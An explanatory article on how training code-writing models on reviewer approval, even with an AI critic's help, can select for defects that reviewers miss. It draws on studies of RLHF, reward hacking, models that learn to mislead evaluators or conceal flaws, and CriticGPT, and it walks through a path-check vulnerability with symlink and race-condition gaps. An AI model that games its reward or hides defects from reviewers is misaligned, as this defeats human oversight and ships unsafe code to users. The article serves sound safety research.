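# How code-writing AI can learn to hide defects from reviewers assisted by an AI critic

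## How people review AI-written code with the help of an AI critic

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is merged into the shared code. On platforms such as GitHub, the author submits the change as a pull request, and a reviewer asks for corrections or approves it for merging. Software teams adopted this routine when people wrote all the code. Language models now write much of it, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume soon exceeds what people can check thoroughly. One response is to have a second model help the human reviewer.

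Reviewing AI-written code with an AI critic involves three parties. The *generator* is the model that writes the code. The *critic* is a model that points out flaws in the generator's code. The *reviewer* is the person who reads the code, with or without the critic's comments, and approves or rejects it. The critic cannot approve or reject code itself, so its comments affect the outcome only if they change what the reviewer does.

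The argument for using a critic is that confirming a bug somebody has already pointed out is easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, when they trained some early critics at OpenAI. They also warned that if nobody checks a model's outputs carefully, the model may learn to produce answers that look good to the evaluator but are wrong in some systematic way. Critics were meant to reduce this danger.

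### One function, from request to approval

A small example shows the parts at work. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the opened file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reused the task to illustrate CriticGPT, OpenAI's GPT-4-based critic, which helped paid reviewers write more thorough critiques. ChatGPT was the generator. Stripped of its comments and error messages, its answer comes to this:

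```python
def get_file_object(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path, "r")
```

The code looks tidy to an unaided reviewer. The full version labels each step, defines its own error type for forbidden access and ends with a usage example. It also blocks the most obvious attacks. A request for "/etc/passwd" fails. So does "/safedir/../etc/passwd", where ".." means "go up one level", because `abspath` collapses the path to "/etc/passwd" before the check runs. Many reviewers would approve the code without looking further.

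The check fails because `startswith` compares characters rather than directories. The path "/safedir-old/keys.txt" begins with "/safedir", so the function opens the file even though "/safedir-old" is a separate directory. A symbolic link, which is a file system entry that redirects to another location, can also get past the check. A link inside "/safedir" that leads to "/etc" passes because `abspath` only tidies the text of the path and doesn't resolve links.

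CriticGPT commented on the line with the check, flagging the use of `startswith` as insecure. The comment mentioned both symbolic links and similarly named directories, and recommended `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method. CriticGPT also criticized other lines, for instance because the function opens files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated how serious those other issues were. The reviewer therefore has to tell one serious finding apart from weaker ones. In McAleese and colleagues' set-up, the critic's comments were already in the reviewer's answer box, and the reviewer could keep, edit or delete them and add more.

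The same flawed prefix check shipped in the Filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol, a program that lets language models work with files only in permitted directories. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records the flaw.

Now suppose the generator revises its function and does what the critic recommended:

```python
    if os.path.commonpath([full_path, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
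```

According to the documentation of Python's *os.path* module, `commonpath` returns the longest sub-path that its inputs share, so it compares whole directory names, and the revised code now rejects "/safedir-old". The code still accepts the symbolic link because it never calls `realpath`, the function that follows links to their destination. The critic's comment named two problems, but the function it recommended fixes only one. A reviewer who compares the revision with the comment will find the recommended function in place, which looks like a good reason to approve.

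A generator could write a subtler version that resolves links with `realpath`, compares whole directory names, and only then opens the file. This closes both holes, but someone who can write to "/safedir" may be able to swap the file for a link between the check and the opening. Security engineers call this a time-of-check time-of-use race condition, and *CWE-367*, a catalogue page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists more than a thousand known vulnerabilities of this kind. A critic that attaches each comment to a quoted line is poorly suited to catching this flaw, because no single line is wrong. The Filesystem server had another variety. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber, the security researcher who reported the server's flaws, describes a check on links that seemed solid at first glance, but the error handling around it undid it.

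A *critic-evading flaw* is a defect that the critic tends to miss. The term applies whether or not the flaw is intentional. People have been writing race conditions like the one above by accident for decades.

### Ground truth and false approval

If the reviewer approves the first version of the function, that is a *false approval*, the approval of a wrong output. We can't rely on the reviewer's opinion to count false approvals, so we need the *ground truth*, which is whether each output is in fact correct, measured by a check that played no part in the approval. For the file function, the check could be a script that tries a range of hostile paths and records which files open.

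Such checks can also miss defects. Perry and colleagues graded an answer as only partially secure if it blocked ".." or symbolic links but not both. A function that applied `realpath` and then `startswith` would block both but still open files in "/safedir-old", so a grader who tried only those two attacks would pass it. When no test can settle the matter, researchers rely on a better-informed opinion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the score used in training with the unanimous verdicts of three leading models from different companies, and describes that panel as a stronger reference rather than ground truth.

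Papers often use "false positive rate" to mean the rate of false approvals, which is the share of defective outputs that the reviewer approves. If a generator writes 100 functions, 20 of them are defective, and the reviewer approves 5 of those 20, the rate is 25 per cent. The share of approved code that is defective is a different figure, and would be about 6 per cent if the reviewer also approved all 80 sound functions. People who build review tools also say "false positive" when a critic complains about sound code, so "false alarm" is a clearer name for that.

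### How ratings train the generator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses reviewers' decisions to change the generator itself, not just the piece of code under review. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise more easily than they can specify. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it among several methods that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described the training loop for summaries, starting from a model that had already learned the task from examples. Applied to code, the loop runs as follows.

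1. Sample outputs. The developers give the generator a request and draw several answers, say one file function with the prefix check and one that resolves links first.
2. Collect ratings. A person compares the answers and picks the better one. If there is a critic, the person reads its comments before choosing.
3. Fit a reward model. People cannot rate everything the generator will write during training, so the developers train another model to predict their choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$.
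4. Update the generator. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator so that its answers earn higher scores.

The usual rule for step 3 is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance that the rater prefers A, and a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent. Training shifts the scores until the predicted choices fit the choices that people made. Step 4 then looks for the generator $\pi$ that maximises

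$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the generator's answers. The second is a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a copy of the model from before this stage, and the constant $\beta$ sets how steep the penalty is. Developers add the penalty because, as Lambert says, the score is at best a proxy for what they want, and a generator trained too hard to raise it gets worse. In production, teams seldom run the loop only once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes teams that keep revising the ratings and the reward model as they go.

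None of the four steps involves opening a file. If the rater in step 2 overlooks "/safedir-old" and prefers the prefix version because it is easier to read, the reward model receives that preference but no information about the vulnerability.

A model can also do the rating, in which case developers call the training reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model that takes the reviewer's place, with its verdict serving as the reward, is a *judge*. The mathematics is the same, but ratings are easier to get, so there can be far more of them. The score also stands for something different. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the new target as a compressed version of one model's approximation of human values, which carries over that model's blind spots. A person advised by a critic may know something the critic does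 not, such as that the server keeps old keys in a neighbouring directory, but a judge working alone has no such second source of information.

A third option for code is to run tests and reward whatever passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, compares the options by whether they are practical at scale, whether they reflect what the user wanted, and whether they hold up against a generator that is learning to exploit them. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges also scale well and cover more, but a stronger generator can exploit them. Expert reviewers do well on the other two criteria but are too expensive to use at scale. The file function shows how little tests can cover. Its first version would pass a suite that opens one file inside "/safedir"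 and tries to open one in "/etc".

### Reward hacking

All of these signals are proxies, so training on them can lead to *reward hacking*, where the measured reward rises without the generator getting better at the task the reward was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues write $r^{\star}$ for the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy that training uses. They define reward hacking more strictly, as training that moves the generator towards outputs that score high on $\tilde{r}$ while $r^{\star}$ gets worse. They tie this to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

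Some researchers use the term "reward hacking" only for more active conduct. *The Verification Horizon* applies it to false positives in which a coding agent passes the tests by exploiting a leak, such as by fetching the published fix from the internet. Ordinary false positives come from gaps in the tests. The broader sense of the term is more useful for code review, because a generator could, without anything like a plan, drift towards flaws that reviewers miss.

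On either definition, a single bad function is weak evidence of reward hacking. ChatGPT's prefix check may be an ordinary mistake that programmers also make. Showing reward hacking requires comparing a generator over time, or comparing one trained on approval with one that was not, and finding that approval rises while ground-truth performance stays flat or falls.

### Filter or training signal

A critic can be used to filter code or to train the generator. As a filter, it comments on the generator's pull request and the reviewer decides whether to accept the code, but the generator does not learn from the reviewer's decision. Trębacz and colleagues describe this use at OpenAI, where a critic that can read and run the whole codebase reviews every pull request and comments on some of them. In training, the critic's comments shape the ratings in step 2 of RLHF, or its verdict is used as the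 reward, and the generator learns from the result. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company had begun to bring critics like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling.

Suppose a generator makes the prefix mistake in ten functions out of a hundred and leaves the race condition in two others, and a critic catches every prefix mistake but never the race condition. This critic is clearly useful as a filter, since it stops ten flawed functions and lets two through. The results will be the same for the next hundred functions because the generator has not changed. Once the critic's verdicts are used to train the generator, the frequency of both defects can change.

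The two jobs also call for different critics. A comment on a pull request costs a developer's attention, so Trębacz and colleagues want a deployed critic to speak only when the expected benefit is worth it:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the harm that a true finding prevents, and the other two terms are the time needed to check the comment and the damage done by a wrong one. Weighing these terms makes the critic less likely to comment when it is unsure. During training nobody has to read the comments, so false alarms are acceptable and the priority is to catch as many errors as possible. They warn that one model used in both roles may fail at both.

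McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a better filter also makes a better training signal. They write that the ideal test would train one generator on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it, then compare the code each writes. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better generator. They also acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong, because a critic may remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce consistent new ones.

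The boundary between filtering and training is not firm, because an approval meant only to filter code in daily work can become a training signal months later if the company trains on its records. The Qwen Team, for example, trained coding models on feedback extracted from users' ordinary sessions. A critic can also put pressure on a generator without any training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which feedback loops produced reward hacking within a single session, while the model's weights stayed fixed. A coding tool creates such a loop when it sends the critic's comments back to the generator and repeats until the critic has nothing to add.

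## The argument that training on approval favours flaws the reviewers miss

Reviewers can only judge what they notice, so code with a flaw they miss earns the same reward as flawless code. The argument that training on approval favours such flaws has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training on approval makes the generator write more of whatever reviewers approve more often than its average output.
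2. Reviewers who work with a critic catch some kinds of flaw much more reliably than others.
3. The generator already writes some code whose flaws they tend to miss.
4. Therefore training shifts the generator's remaining errors towards the flaws they miss.

The conclusion is about the mix of errors, so it can hold even if the generator makes fewer errors overall. The stronger claim that hidden flaws make up a growing share of all the generator's output needs a fourth premise, that correct code on these tasks is too rare, or too rarely approved, to displace them.

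In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make the argument using three rewards: the true objective $R^*$, the verdict $R^{\text{human}}$ of a person with limited time, and the automatic score $R^{\text{train}}$ that stands in for that verdict during training. Harm arises when a flaw raises both $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ but leaves $R^*$ unchanged, which Wen and colleagues then found happening with human reviewers. A generator may also find an oddity in $R^{\text{train}}$ that any person would see through, but this does little harm because reviewers reject the result.

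Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a version of the argument for evaluators who see only part of what happened. In their example an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can send error messages to "/dev/null", which discards them, and an evaluator who takes a clean log as good news will reward this. For the general proof, let $J$ be the true value of a way of behaving, $J_{\text{obs}}$ the value it appears to have, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. Then

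$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best. Compared with the best behaviour, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either the evaluator overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the evaluator underestimates it less and the agent has sacrificed real performance to achieve this, which they call overjustification. Code that suppresses its own errors without reporting them would be an instance of deceptive inflation. A function with so many checks and so much logging for the reviewer's benefit that it runs too slowly might be an instance of overjustification. The proof describes the optimum of training, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

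### Selection, avoidance and concealment

The premises say nothing about what the generator knows. Three quite different situations fit them.

The generator sometimes writes a race condition for the same reasons people do. If reviewers miss it and approve the code, training makes such flaws more common, even if the generator has no intent to hide them and no information about the critic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes errors that training could reinforce in this way. Three unrelated model architectures produced the same characteristic wrong programs before any training, and a weak set of tests then rewarded them.

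Selection can produce misleading code without any intent to deceive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes work by Pourcel and colleagues in which one model wrote programming puzzles to exercise a given set of skills, and another read the source code and labelled the skills it required. The first model began opening its code with comments that claimed skills such as tree traversal, even though the script below was simple and unrelated. The labeller based its labels on these comments. *AI Finds A Way* calls this lying, but the model's prompt had named those skills, and the model could repeat them in a comment without planning to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the labeller only the code.

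In *learned avoidance*, the generator picks up a pattern in what the critic flags. It might stop using `startswith` on file paths because the critic always flags it, without having learned to resolve symbolic links. Unlike the effects of plain selection, this habit carries over to tasks the generator has never seen. People can also learn to avoid what a critic catches. When McAleese and colleagues collected bugs to train CriticGPT, they asked contractors to check each inserted bug against a critic and keep those it missed at least once in three tries. Nobody enforced the rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler and harder for both the critics and the research team to spot.

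Concealment means that the generator recognises the flaw and writes the code so that the reviewer won't find it. Approval alone can't establish this, since a concealed race condition and an accidental one look the same in the code. Establishing it requires evidence of what the generator knew, for instance from its written reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' term "unintended sophistry", "unintended" means that the developers did not set out to train a misleading model. It leaves open whether the model itself intended to mislead.

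The choice of remedy depends partly on which of these is happening. Asking the generator to list the weaknesses of its own code might expose a flaw it had concealed, but not one it cannot recognise. The argument requires only selection, which is also the easiest of them to quantify.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. On a set of hard tasks, 2 per cent of the code a generator writes is correct, 90 per cent is plainly flawed and 8 per cent is critic-evading. Reviewers with a critic approve 95 per cent of the correct code, 10 per cent of the plainly flawed code and 70 per cent of the critic-evading code. The developers keep only the approved samples, retrain the generator to match them, and repeat the process.

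In the first round reviewers approve 16.5 per cent of all samples. This total consists of $0.02 \times 0.95 = 1.9$ per cent correct code, $0.90 \times 0.10 = 9$ per cent plainly flawed code and $0.08 \times 0.70 = 5.6$ per cent evading code. Correct code therefore makes up $1.9/16.5 = 11.5$ per cent of what the retrained generator writes. The table shows three rounds of this process and adds a second run in which reviewers work without the critic and approve 95 per cent of correct code, 50 per cent of plainly flawed code and 80 per cent of evading code.

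| | Correct | Plainly flawed | Critic-evading | Approval | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With critic, start | 2.0% | 90.0% | 8.0% | 16.5% | 15% |
| After round 1 | 11.5% | 54.5% | 33.9% | 40.2% | 33% |
| After round 2 | 27.2% | 13.6% | 59.2% | 68.7% | 59% |
| After round 3 | 37.7% | 2.0% | 60.3% | 78.2% | 68% |
| Without critic, start | 2.0% | 90.0% | 8.0% | 53.3% | 52% |
| After round 3 | 10.1% | 65.9% | 24.0% | 61.7% | 58% |

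The critic improves the code. After three rounds, about 38 per cent of the generator's code is correct with the critic, compared with 10 per cent without it. Someone who uses only approved code also does better, since 46 per cent of that code is correct with the critic, compared with 15 per cent without it.

With the critic, about 97 per cent of the remaining flaws are critic-evading, against 27 per cent without it. The reviewers approve each kind of code exactly as often as before, but their false approval rate has climbed from 15 to 68 per cent because nearly all the flawed code that now reaches them is the kind they tend to miss. That is higher than the 58 per cent rate for reviewers who never had a critic. A team that measured its reviewers' false approval rate before training and relied on it afterwards would greatly underestimate the share of flawed code they approve.

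Filtering alone would produce neither this shift nor the improvement. If the team drew samples until a reviewer approved one, the approved sample would be correct 11.5 per cent of the time, however many draws that took. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue more generally in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling cannot lower a checker's chance of passing a wrong answer, and that this chance limits accuracy however much computing is used.

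### When hidden flaws fade and when they last

The share of evading code in the example peaks in round three. Its approval rate is lower than that of correct code, and the difference compounds. Writing $c_t$ and $e_t$ for the shares of correct and critic-evading code after $t$ rounds, and $a_c$ and $a_e$ for their approval rates,

$$\frac{c_t}{e_t} = \frac{c_0}{e_0}\left(\frac{a_c}{a_e}\right)^t$$

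The ratio of correct code to evading code starts at 1 to 4, and each round multiplies it by $0.95/0.70$, or about 1.36. Correct code overtakes evading code in round five and makes up 99 per cent of the output by round twenty, so in this example more training is enough to fix the problem.

Evading code keeps its share of the output if reviewers approve it as often as correct code. The ratio of correct to evading code then stays at 1 to 4, and the generator settles at 20 per cent correct code with an approval rate close to 95 per cent. No one could tell from the approval figures that four fifths of the output is wrong.

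Flawed code also keeps its lead if the generator rarely writes correct code. If correct code started at one sample in 10,000, it would need 22 rounds to overtake. Even that assumes some correct code is sampled, and a batch of 1,000 samples has a 90 per cent chance of containing none for training to reinforce. This is most likely on hard tasks, which some evidence suggests also produce more false approvals. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that solutions accepted by automatic grading but not by manual checking were more common on harder benchmarks.

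Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach similar conclusions for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores each sample against others drawn for the same request. They compare it to natural selection. Let TPR be the rate at which the checker approves correct outputs and FPR the false approval rate. The direction of learning then depends on the sign of

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

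If $J$ is positive, wrong outputs disappear over training, and the checker's errors only slow this down. If $J$ is zero, the share of wrong outputs stays the same, and if $J$ is negative, wrong outputs come to dominate. Rad and colleagues also find that correct outputs that start with zero probability stay at zero.

$J$ is surely positive for most reviewers, but it averages over all wrong outputs and can hide one kind that they approve more often than correct code. Suppose reviewers in the example approve 99 per cent of evading code instead of 70. Such code is rare at first, so the false approval rate starts at only 17 per cent and $J$ at 0.78, which looks like excellent review. The share of correct code rises from 2 to 18 per cent over three rounds. By then almost all the wrong code is evading code, $J$ has fallen just below zero, and correct code begins to decline. For hidden flaws to die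 out, reviewers must approve correct code more often than *every* kind of wrong code the generator can produce.

Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers support this reading. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted answers close to the right one. The false approval rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about the fiftieth training step, and progress stalled. Across several such faults, the error rate at the start did not predict how training ended. Random errors are far less harmful, because they contain no pattern to learn. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports code training in which the best reward was 0.892 when the checker randomly passed 5 per cent of wrong programs and failed 5 per cent of correct ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30 per cent. These runs used a single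 random seed, so small differences between them mean little, but training clearly tolerated frequent random errors.

A critic's blind spots could fall anywhere between these extremes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the weak tests rewarded wrong programs, but training did not make those programs more common. The positive average would predict that result. The paper still calls averages the wrong level of detail for checking a reward, because the harm varied between kinds of error.

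#### False alarms

Selection acts on correct code too. Suppose half the correct code in the example uses a construction that the critic wrongly flags, and reviewers approve only 60 per cent of that half. After three rounds, only a fifth of the correct code uses the construction, and correct code reaches 27 per cent of all code instead of 38. Reviewers approve 70 per cent of evading code, so in every round it gains on correct code that uses the construction. On a task where every correct solution uses it, evading code eventually displaces correct code, and more training makes things worse.

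False alarms seem to do little harm when the model can find another sound solution. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected correct answers if they contained a common mathematical formatting mark. The model dropped the mark and ended up about as accurate as it would have been with a perfect checker. Trębacz and colleagues' advice that false alarms are acceptable during training is therefore reasonable for tasks with many good solutions, but riskier for those with only one. It is hard to reduce false alarms without missing more real problems. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tend to cover more of the real problems but also contain more invented ones and more nitpicks.

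### The general form, and overoptimisation

Few developers train by keeping approved samples and starting again. For the usual RLHF objective, with its drift penalty of weight $\beta$, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the optimum:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Each output $x$ keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z$ rescales the total to one. The ratio of correct to evading code is again the starting ratio times a factor for the difference in reward:

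$$\frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi^*(e)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e)}\, e^{(r_c - r_e)/\beta}$$

The worked example is the special case in which the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate and $\beta = 1/t$, so three rounds correspond to a penalty weight of one third. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved this correspondence in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* for generators retrained on the outputs people pick from a very large set. They also proved that the process converges on the highest-rated outputs that the starting model could already produce, and whether those outputs are correct depends on the raters.

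A strong penalty keeps evading code rare if it was rare to begin with, but it also keeps correct code rare. In the original example, the worst point for training to stop is in the middle, after it has removed the obvious flaws but before correct code has become more common than code with hidden flaws. The middle is the best point in the variant where reviewers approve 99 per cent of evading code. A developer who sees only approval rates cannot tell which of the two cases applies.

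Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the rise and fall carefully. Human ratings were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a generator against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$, which means drawing $n$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and later fell, even though the proxy score continued to rise. With $d$ for the square root of the drift from the starting model, the gold score followed

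$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how fast optimisation pays off at first and $\gamma$ how soon the proxy's mistakes catch up. For best-of-$n$ the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\gamma$, and more comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 a proxy barely beat chance. The drift penalty worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score that the generator reached at a given distance.

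Well-behaved random noise in the proxy only slows the rise, so it could not by itself explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the proxy giving too high a score to outputs unlike anything in its training data. Reaching such outputs takes a lot of optimisation, just as the 99 per cent flaws took three rounds to dominate.

The result is often quoted to support the argument about approval, but it covers only part of that argument. Since the gold model stands in for the human rater, the curves measure the gap between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$. Gao and colleagues note that they did not capture the other gap, where raters choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They also expected no deliberate manipulation from models of that strength, and warned that the scaling laws might break down once models became capable of it.

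Later work has refined the laws without closing that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. With $M$ comparisons and a drift budget $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

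$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Doubling the drift that the data can support therefore means roughly squaring the number of comparisons, say from 10,000 to 100 million, for a gain about 40 per cent larger. The extra comparisons allow a more faithful imitation of the raters, but if none of the raters can see a certain flaw, no number of their comparisons will contain information about it.

### Would a better critic solve it?

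A natural reply is that a better critic would miss fewer flaws. In the worked example, this helps a great deal. If an improved critic exposes three quarters of the evading code, the generator starts with 2 per cent correct code, 96 per cent plainly flawed and 2 per cent evading. After three rounds, 69 per cent of the code is correct instead of 38 per cent, and 27 per cent is evading instead of 60 per cent. Evading code still makes up 88 per cent of the flawed code that remains.

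The gain came from the better starting ratio of correct to evading code, and harder tasks can undo it. If the team responds to its improved critic by assigning harder work, where only 0.5 per cent of the generator's code is correct at the start, the ratio returns to 1 to 4. After three rounds, 35 per cent of the code is correct and 57 per cent is evading, almost the same as with the old critic. So the critic has to improve about as fast as the work gets harder.

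The example also treats the critic's blind spots as fixed, but a generator in training may find new ones. *RLAC* (2025) tested this with a critic that proposes a test case the code is likely to fail and an external validator that checks whether it does. When the critic stayed fixed while the generator trained, the share of proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent in three rounds. The share stayed above 39 per cent when the critic trained alongside the generator.

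Better code can't fully explain the frozen critic's decline. Better code does have fewer errors to expose, but the generator that faced the co-trained critic improved more, solving 93.3 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, against 92.1 per cent with the frozen critic. That is a difference of only about two problems out of 164, so the detection rates are the more interesting result. The co-trained critic also had an advantage that code review often lacks, a validator that checked whether it was right. *RLAC* reports a parallel experiment on writing biographies in which random verdicts replaced the validator's, and the generator ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

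*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, partly supports the reply. More accurate checkers train better models, but by less than their accuracy would suggest. One checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. Patching known weaknesses can work well. In one study, training a judge further on phrases that had fooled it cut average false approvals per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse those approvals had caused. But a fresh search then found new phrases that fooled the patched judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

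Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the generator can find and reproduce it. They concede that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family and most of the tasks were mathematical. Still, their conclusion suggests that a new critic needs a stricter test than a fixed set of bugs, with developers measuring it on the current generator's code and again as training proceeds. In one study outside reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the models writing the answers became stronger.

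## Tests with planted flaws: what assisted reviewers catch and miss

How badly training on approval goes wrong depends on which flaws reviewers miss, but missed flaws are hard to count because nobody has a list of them. Researchers therefore plant flaws in outputs themselves and record what they added. They show each output to a critic, a reviewer working alone and a reviewer who can read the critic's comments, then count how often each finds the planted flaw.

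The written record of planted flaws serves as ground truth. Without it, we couldn't tell whether a reviewer who reports more problems with a critic's help is finding more real flaws or accepting imaginary ones. The planted flaws need checking too, because a change meant as a bug may do no harm. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark that injects bugs into machine-learning code, measures how each change affects the final result and records real bugs separately from changes that had no effect and any that improved the result.

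### Misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran an early version of this test on summaries. Paid labelers each wrote an honest summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and another with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, which they also described. Other labelers then listed every problem they could find. Half also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any with a click.

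Labelers who saw the critiques found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who didn't, give or take 5 points. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the other labelers' findings, and accepted 71 per cent of those made with assistance and 73 per cent of those made without it. The critiques therefore helped labelers produce more findings of about the same quality, but assisted labelers still missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

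Saunders and colleagues also compared models of five sizes. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, even when people had found a fault in them. But the models' ability to critique improved faster with size, so a large model was more likely than a small one to find the faults in its own summaries. The team had only trained its models to imitate human examples, though, and did not know whether the trend would hold if reinforcement learning were used to train both the answers and the critiques.

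A critic also has to put what it recognises into words. To test this, Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could generate an answer, recognise a flawed one and write a critique explaining the flaw. They drew two answers to the same question and picked one in three different ways: at random, by the model's own score for whether the answer was flawed, or by how serious a problem the model's critique had raised, as judged by a person. Call the average quality of the chosen answers $Q_G$, $Q_D$ and $Q_C$. The difference

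$$Q_D - Q_C$$

then estimates how much the model can recognise but leaves out of its critiques. It was positive for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, and negative for addition and reading-comprehension quizzes. It showed no consistent tendency to shrink as models grew. Part of the difference may be harmless, since a model could learn to recognise a careless writer's style without knowing of any particular mistake. Where it is real, a reviewer who relies on the critic's comments will approve flaws that the same model could have detected.

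Models trained to detect bugs in code can miss ones that an AI critic catches. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the team's AI critics still caught the bug about 54 per cent of the time.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained CriticGPT mostly on planted bugs. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert bugs that a critic would sometimes miss, and described each bug as though they had caught it in review. OpenAI twice updated the critic that the contractors were trying to fool, so much of the later data contained bugs meant to get past an early version of CriticGPT. The contractors then ranked their own description of the bug against three model-written critiques of the altered code. The rest of the training was standard RLHF, applied to critiques instead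 of code.

Planting bugs made the contractors' feedback more reliable. They often disagreed about which critique of ordinary code was better, but they agreed more when they knew of a specific bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs.

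The last step takes place when the critic is in use. A search procedure repeatedly makes the critic quote a passage of code and comment on it. It generates 28 candidate critiques in this way and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of $\lambda$ would produce the best ratings for training a generator.

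Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. A second test used natural errors that ChatGPT had made. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63 per cent of comparisons on this test. A rater had already caught each of these errors, so the test provides little evidence about errors that people tend to miss.

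Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They mainly improved accuracy, with the pair reporting fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT did alone. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones. Deleting comments reduces false alarms but can't expose a flaw the critic missed.

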